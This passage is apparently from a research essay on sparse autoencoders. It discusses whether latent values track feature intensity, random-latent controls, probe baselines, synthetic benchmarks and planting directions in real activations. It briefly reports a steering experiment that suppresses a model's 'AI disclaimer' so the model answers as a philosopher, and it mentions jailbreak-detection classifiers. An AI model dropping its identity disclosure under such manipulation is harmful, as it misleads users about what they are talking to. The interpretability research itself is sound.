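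These results show that the latents together contain graded information about emotion, but not that any single latent's value tracks emotion by degree. The English emotion set in one Gemma autoencoder had 8,249 latents, about half the dictionary, and decision trees can combine them in whatever way improves prediction. A tree can also use only whether a latent's value is above some cutoff and ignore its exact size. With enough latents that each fire on a few words, the trees could predict fine differences in valence just from which latents fire.

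*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) compares emotional speech with neutral speech while keeping the words and the speaker the same, a design that could test single latents well. However, its selectivity score compares how often a latent fires, not how strongly. Recording the same sentence at several levels of anger and averaging the latent's value at each level would test whether that value tracks intensity.

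### Matched random latents as a control

Even a latent that tracks an attribute on new data may reflect information that the network doesn't use. An experimenter can test for use by changing the latent's value and measuring the effect on the output. Almost any change of sufficient size has some effect, though, so the test needs a baseline. Matched random latents provide one:

1. Change the chosen latent's value and record the average change in the output.
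2. Make a change of similar size to many randomly chosen latents.
3. Compare the first effect with the distribution of the others.

Suppose removing a sentiment latent shifts the model's predicted rating by 0.3 stars. If removing a random latent of similar size shifts it by the same amount, we can't attribute the shift to sentiment.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) shows how much this control can change a conclusion. The study used 45 trading sessions of data and a small network that forecasts implied volatility for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Implied volatility is the size of future price movements inferred from option prices. Financial inputs have exact numerical descriptions, so the references contained no human judgement.

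The autoencoder did well on the usual checks. Five families of concepts appeared consistently across training seeds. Ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) on the latent values predicted four descriptors on new data, with R² between 0.27 and 0.49: the current price, the volatility of options priced near it, and two measures of how volatility varies between options.

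The study then replaced latent values and compared the effects with those of random latents. Only one family, moneyness geometry, passed this test. It describes how far an option's strike price is from the current price, and changing one of its latents had 4.49 times the baseline effect. Every other family's average effect was at or below its baseline. One interaction, between moneyness and an earlier measure of skew, also exceeded those of random pairs of latents (p = 0.030).

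The study shows that the latents can predict a descriptor even when the forecast is no more sensitive to it than to anything else. It doesn't show that the best-predicted descriptor was the one the network used, because moneyness is not one of the four descriptors with published R² values. The R² values also have the two-function problem, because a value of 0.27 could mean that the network keeps little information about the descriptor or that the autoencoder loses it. Running the same regression on the raw activations would distinguish the two.

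A similar gap between prediction and steering appears in a large language model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) turned probes for five behavioural traits into steering vectors. The risk-calibration probe had an R² of 0.795, but steering with it only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Steering with the deference probe worked, although its R² was lower, at 0.737.

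Sometimes the vectors whose readings best predict a model's choices also influence those choices most. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and calculated a preference score for each activity. The "blissful" vector's reading correlated with these scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. These are the most striking of 171 emotions, but with 64 activities, the best of 171 unrelated readings would reach only about 0.4 by chance. Across the 35 vectors they tested by steering, each vector's effect on preferences closely followed its original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

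Random latents are also a useful baseline for prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) tested whether semantic latents improve predictions of how long people take to read each word. On one dataset, adding them to a model that already included word length and frequency raised the log-likelihood by 38.4. Adding the same number of random non-semantic latents raised it by 2.1, which was not significant. Without that comparison, the improvement might have come from adding any set of latents. The study first compressed the latents into 50 components, so it tests them as a group and does not test the values of individual latents.

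How random latents should be matched to the chosen one depends on the test. For steering, *SharedSAE* matches each latent with a random one whose contribution has the same length, and a panel of language models scores the resulting texts without being told which latent produced them. For a correlation with ratings, matching the firing rate matters more, because a latent that fires on half of all texts has more chances to correlate with a rating than one that fires on only five texts. The random latents should also go through the same selection as the chosen one, or be scored only on the second half of the data.

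### How good a reference is a probe?

Researchers can use planted data to check probes against the truth before using them as a reference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on SynthSAEBench activations to detect the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder, a Matryoshka model, reached about 0.88. Supervised probes also outperform autoencoders at detection in real language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap is a real limitation of current autoencoders.

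The comparison favours the probes somewhat. Each probe had its own detection threshold, chosen from 499 candidates to maximise F1 on validation data, while each latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. Raising that cutoff could remove weak false firings and improve a latent's F1 without retraining. The probes were also trained on the true labels and covered the common features, while each latent was scored on whichever feature its decoder direction matched best.

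A larger problem for testing intensity is that both scores measure only detection. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's presence raises the projection onto its direction by about 4.5, more than four times the standard deviation of the interference, so features are usually easy to detect. But when a feature is present, its intensity varies less than the interference, so a probe could detect the feature almost perfectly and still estimate its intensity poorly.

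A logistic probe's output is also the log-odds that the feature is present, so, as with Lee and colleagues' latents, a high value could mean either that the feature is strong or that it is almost certainly present. A better reference for intensity would be a regression trained on graded labels and tested on inputs that all contain the attribute. Comparing its predictions with the true intensities in planted data would show how far to trust it.

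### What the value adds to on and off

If latent values measure strength, reducing them to on or off should lose information, but many researchers do this anyway. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a statistical method for finding concepts in text, does so by default on the grounds that the size of a latent's value is poorly understood.

Gallifant and colleagues tested how binarizing latent values affects classification accuracy. They summed each latent's values over each text in Gemma 2 models, set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained logistic regressions on the results for tasks such as detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. Binarizing the full dictionary worked about as well as the best alternative, which kept only the strongest latents on each token, with their values intact. Binarizing those smaller selections could lower accuracy.

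The labels were all yes or no, so the results don't show whether on-off latents would also be enough to predict a degree. With between 16,000 and 131,000 latents in the full dictionary, the number of active latents could indicate strength even if each latent's own value were lost. For example, a mildly hostile text might switch on two latents for hostility and a very hostile one five. Because activations are summed across tokens before the cutoff is applied, whether a latent counts as on can depend on how many tokens it fires on.

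Klotz and colleagues studied image models by creating pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. Matching with on-off values gave better agreement than matching with the full values. But the changes in the images were also on or off. Images of a belly with gradually bolder stripes would test whether the full values add information.

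Another approach is to train autoencoders whose latents can only be zero or one, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. Reconstruction became worse, so the values in ordinary autoencoders do carry information about the activation. The binary latents initially seemed easier to interpret, which Quirke and colleagues attribute to removing uninterpretable information that continuous values can carry. However, binary training produced more latents that fire extremely often and have no clear meaning. Ordinary latents scored slightly better on interpretability after an adjustment for firing frequency.

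*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full explanation of a latent must either account for the size of its value or show that the size doesn't matter. It tests the second possibility on the internal units of specially trained transformers. For each unit, it tries cutoffs at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way between the lowest and highest values, and replaces every value with the average on its side of the cutoff. The transformers could still perform many of their tasks after this change, although the results were noisy. These tasks were simple, however, and a model that has to judge how angry a customer is might depend more on the size of the values.

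The usual check of a latent's label has the same limitation. A language model is given a description of the latent and predicts whether it will fire on new texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that such checks can't establish whether the description distinguishes high values from low ones. A latent labelled "anger" could pass even if how strongly it fired was unrelated to how angry the text was.

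A single latent can be tested directly using only texts on which it fires and graded labels for those texts. An on-off version of the latent has the same value on all of these texts, so it can't predict differences in their grades. If the latent's value correlates with the grade on data that wasn't used to select the latent, it therefore contains information that the on-off version lacks. Measuring the same correlation for random latents with a similar firing rate shows how much correlation to expect from text length and other shared influences.

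## How far a result on planted data carries over to a real model

Applying a result from planted data to a language model requires assuming that the model resembles the data in the ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try to rely less on this assumption by presenting SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders are designed for activations that are sums of feature directions, and the benchmark's activations are exactly that. They argue that an autoencoder that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work in a language model, where activations may not be such sums.

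None of the five kinds of sparse autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained recovered the benchmark's linear features perfectly, so linear features do not guarantee perfect recovery. This answers the common defence that sparse autoencoders do badly on language models because real features are not linear.

A sparse autoencoder's failure to recover feature intensities on planted data carries over to a real model only if the real model is at least as hard as the benchmark in every other respect. A success carries over only if the real model's features are linear directions whose length encodes intensity. It is uncertain whether either condition holds.

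### Failures can depend on unknown settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the overlap between them, the strength of their correlations and the depth of their hierarchies, because nobody knows these for a language model. They also warn that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to simulate.

Whether an autoencoder appears to measure intensity can depend on these guesses. The table below applies the regression dilution formula to a typical SynthSAEBench feature and to three variations. It gives the slope for estimating intensity from the dot product with the feature's direction when the feature is present. A slope near one means the dot product is a good guide to intensity, and a slope near zero means it is almost useless.

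| Setting | Interference (standard deviation) | Best slope |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, 768 dimensions | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2,304 dimensions, intensities three times as spread out | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2,304 dimensions, ten times as many active features | 1.8 | 0.1 |

An encoder that fails to track intensity on the standard benchmark might therefore do well in a real model, or it might do even worse. *Beyond SAEs* found that recovery varied just as widely across the 16 synthetic settings, and notes that it is unclear which of them best resembles real activations.

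Some failures depend much less on the assumptions used to build the planted data. The offset from an L1 penalty comes from the loss function, and absorption needs little more than a pair of nested features. These findings are safer to carry over to a real model than a particular correlation, which holds for one dictionary size and one spread of intensities.

### Patterns that appear in both settings

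Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend the benchmark's realism by pointing to five patterns that it shares with autoencoders trained on language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents but reconstruct activations relatively poorly.
- Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activation, reconstruct best but have poor latents.
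- Supervised probes detect features better than latents do.
- Allowing more active latents catches more of a feature's occurrences but causes more false firings.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders perform almost equally well.

This is some evidence that the benchmark is not wildly unrealistic, but it doesn't help much with working out the unknown settings. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates, spread of intensities and depth of hierarchy, Matryoshka autoencoders still had the best latents and matching pursuit the best reconstruction, so we can't use this pattern to tell which settings are right.

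The five patterns also don't cover how a latent's value varies with intensity. To check this, an experimenter could compare the real model and the planted data on quantities that can be measured without knowing the true intensities, such as the bias measure γ or the spread of a latent's nonzero values. If L1 autoencoders had a γ of 0.8 on the real model and 0.98 on the planted data with the same number of active latents, the planted data would be a poor guide to shrinkage in that model.

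### Features that do not lie along one line

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that all features are linear directions from the weak claim that some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong claim and notes that evidence that one feature is linear does not justify concluding that another is. Whether a success on planted data carries over to a real model therefore has to be established separately for each feature.

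Character counting is a clear case where a result on planted data would not carry over. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. They averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 percent of the variation. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about the line break, so the model uses this curve.

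Gurnee and colleagues also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can span several layers. Ten of its latents together cover the curve, each responding to part of it. One fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. If the first latent's response is symmetrical, it has the same value at 40 characters as at 50, and only the second latent distinguishes the two. The value of either latent indicates how close the count is to the middle of that latent's range, not how large it is. A linear probe would not reveal this, because it predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the activations lie along a curve, not a line.

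Planted data can include such features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* writes the activation as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

where the columns of each S span a small subspace and each f is a vector instead of a single number. The experimenter can then record both a feature's position on its curve and its overall strength. Scoring is harder, because a group of latents has to be matched to each feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such groups to place cells in the brain, which each fire in one region of space and together indicate where an animal is.

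A direction's meaning can also change with its length. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to memorise and repeat up to nine tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored the token at each position at a different scale. As a simplified example, suppose a network writes the direction for "b" at length 1 if "b" comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. A latent that recovered this length perfectly would output 0.5 for "b" in second place, and a user would wrongly conclude that "b" was only weakly present.

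Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing one token's direction with another's, at the scale used for that position. The two smallest networks then produced the altered sequence 83 and 87 percent of the time. Swapping tokens in a separate linear subspace for each position never worked in these networks, but always worked in one with 1,024 units. Networks with enough units may therefore tend to use linear codes, which is mildly reassuring for language models.

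The evidence from language models is less direct. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added the decoder direction of an "AI disclaimer" latent to activations in Qwen3-1.7B. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a strength of 1,000, none did. At 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar switch, and its answers remained coherent. These strengths may push activations outside the range the models produce without steering, so the direction might still have one meaning in ordinary use.

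An experimenter can check the ordinary range of a latent's values by reading texts from several levels of that range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) does something similar for individual neurons, assigning each concept a range of values around that concept's average. If a latent's low and high values went with different concepts, its value could not be the intensity of either one.

### Checking real-model benchmarks against planted features

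Planted data can also test the scores that researchers use on real models. SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores, relies on indirect measures of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checked whether three of these measures ranked them in the same order as their true quality:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few of the most informative latents.
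- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks that the other classes are unaffected.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier that relies on an irrelevant attribute, deletes the latents for that attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

| Score | Latents used or deleted | Rank correlation with decoder cosine |
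|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

The audit also included a perfect autoencoder, whose decoder contained the true directions and whose latent values were the exact intensities. When ten latents were deleted, it scored worse on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

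TPP and SCR failed on a real model as well as on planted data, so here a failure did carry over, although it was a failure of the scores and not of an autoencoder. When the audit deleted 500 latents from autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

SCR's correlation with true quality still depended on the synthetic settings. It was 0.90 when intensities were 2.5 times as spread out and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders. Correlations between unrelated rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance may account for part of the difference.

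The audit's measures of true quality ignore the size of latent values. Sparse probing also uses only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder in the audit barely changed its score, from 0.858 to 0.857. A good sparse probing score is therefore no evidence that a latent's value, multiplied by its decoder direction, gives the feature's real contribution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained autoencoders with versions whose key components were frozen at random values, and the frozen versions matched the trained ones on sparse probing, automated labelling and causal editing.

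An experimenter could easily extend the audit to intensities by measuring the slope of each latent's response curve in the same 35 autoencoders and checking whether any SAEBench score predicts that slope.

### Agreement between training runs

If two autoencoders trained from different random seeds give the same latent values, those values seem less likely to be accidents of training. *Beyond SAEs* tested this on its synthetic data by comparing agreement between runs with recovery of the planted features, across methods and settings. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.99 for latent values and 0.90 for decoder directions.

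The paper then measured agreement on activations from two vision models and two small language models. Its own method, ConSDL, averaged 0.78 for latent values and 0.84 for directions, while six existing kinds of autoencoder averaged about 0.57 and 0.71. ConSDL's agreement is well below its near-perfect recovery on synthetic data. The paper suggests this may be because real activations contain more concepts, more uneven frequencies or nonlinear features.

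The correlation of 0.99 was measured across autoencoders ranging from almost complete failure to almost perfect recovery. Agreement can evidently separate these extremes, but it may not distinguish two fairly good autoencoders. It also gives an upper limit on recovery but no useful lower limit. Suppose matched latents from two runs each have a correlation of ρ with the true intensity. They agree at ρ² if their errors are independent, and can agree perfectly at any ρ if they share errors. Whatever their errors, they agree at 2ρ² − 1 or more. For a typical pair that agrees at 0.78, the correlation with the true intensity is therefore about 0.88 if the errors are independent, and at most 0.94 in any case.

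Low agreement is thus more informative than high agreement, as long as both latents represent the same feature. Two runs may learn different features if the model has more features than the autoencoder has latents.

Runs with the same loss function are likely to share errors. If two L1 autoencoders both output 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 at intensities of 1, 2 and 4, they agree perfectly even though both underestimate each intensity by 0.5. In the earlier absorption example, two runs that absorbed the child in the same way would also agree perfectly, even though the parent latent's correlation with the true intensity was 0.39.

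*Beyond SAEs* gives an example from a real model of latent values agreeing despite shrinkage. On CLIP, the version of ConSDL without refitting or the penalty on similar latents had the highest agreement in latent values, 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the full method. That version's L1 penalty should make an isolated feature's value 1.2 too low, in the units of the training activations. About three-quarters of its latents were also near-duplicates of others. But shrunken values don't always agree better, because refitting raised agreement from 0.17 to 0.73 on Pythia-160M.

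*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* notes that autoencoders could consistently learn similar concepts even though those concepts are not the ones encoded in the data. Comparing different kinds of autoencoder reduces the risk, because they share fewer biases. If an L1 latent's value is always 0.5 below that of a matching JumpReLU latent, the L1 penalty is the likely cause.

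### Planting a direction in real activations

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) connects planted data to a real model by taking its planted directions from the decoder of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. These directions are more realistic than random ones, but the firing is still simulated, with each feature present on 20 percent of samples. The paper also leaves out any direction with a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more to one already chosen, which removes the overlaps that cause the most interference.

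It is possible to keep real activations and invent only one feature. The experimenter takes activations from texts that do not contain a concept, chooses a direction v of length one, and adds it at a known strength a:

x′ = x + av

For a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the effect on a latent with encoder row e is easy to calculate. If the latent's pre-activation was z₀, it becomes

z = z₀ + a(e · v)

On each text, the latent's value therefore rises linearly once it fires, with slope e · v. The texts differ only in z₀, which determines how much of the direction is needed to make the latent fire. In the invented example below, e · v is 1, the encoder is a ReLU, and z₀ is −0.5, −1 and −2 on three texts.

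| Planted strength | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.83 |

The average bends at low strengths because the texts have different firing points. For these encoders, one dot product and one pass over ordinary texts give the whole curve. TopK autoencoders need the full experiment because their latents compete, as do autoencoders that rescale each activation, because planting changes its length. The following function works for all of them:

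```python
# acts: real activations from texts without the concept
# v: direction of length one; j: index of the latent
def planted_curve(acts, v, j, strengths):
    for a in strengths:
        f = encode(acts + a * v)[:, j].detach()
        print(a, (f > 0).float().mean().item(), f.mean().item())
```

If the planted direction v is the latent's own decoder direction, the experiment tests only whether the encoder is consistent with the decoder. A direction from another source gives a more independent test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes a concept's direction by taking the activation for a prompt about one word and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. Its vectors for Gemma 3 27B have an average length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982, so multiplying them all by 4, as the paper does in most experiments, plants some concepts more strongly than others.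 A test of intensity should first scale each vector to length one.

Planting a second feature can reveal absorption. The experimenter subtracts the average activation for texts about other animals from the average for texts about dogs, then adds the resulting "dog" direction to the activations for texts about cats. If the "animal" latent's value drops, its encoder row has a negative component along the dog direction.

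No published study seems to have plotted sparse autoencoder latents in this way. The closest is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests autoencoders that describe activations in words. It added vectors for 58 concepts to a Qwen model's activations on 48 documents, with strengths set relative to the layer's median activation length. A second language model judged whether each description mentioned the concept. This gives a detection rate at each strength, but no latent values. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also varied the strength of a known direction, but examined the text the model wrote.

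Planting a feature tests an encoder against real interference, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess how many features there are or how they overlap. It can't test how the model itself encodes a concept, because the experimenter adds the feature along a straight line. If the model's activations move along a curve as anger increases, a latent could respond perfectly to the planted direction and still measure anger in text poorly.

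It also does not test whether training would have found the feature. To test this, the experimenter could plant a random direction in 1 percent of the training activations, at widely varying strengths, and train a new autoencoder on the modified data. A feature planted at random would have no parent features and no features that regularly occur with it, so absorption and hedging would largely not affect its latent. Planting it only in texts about one topic would make the test more realistic.
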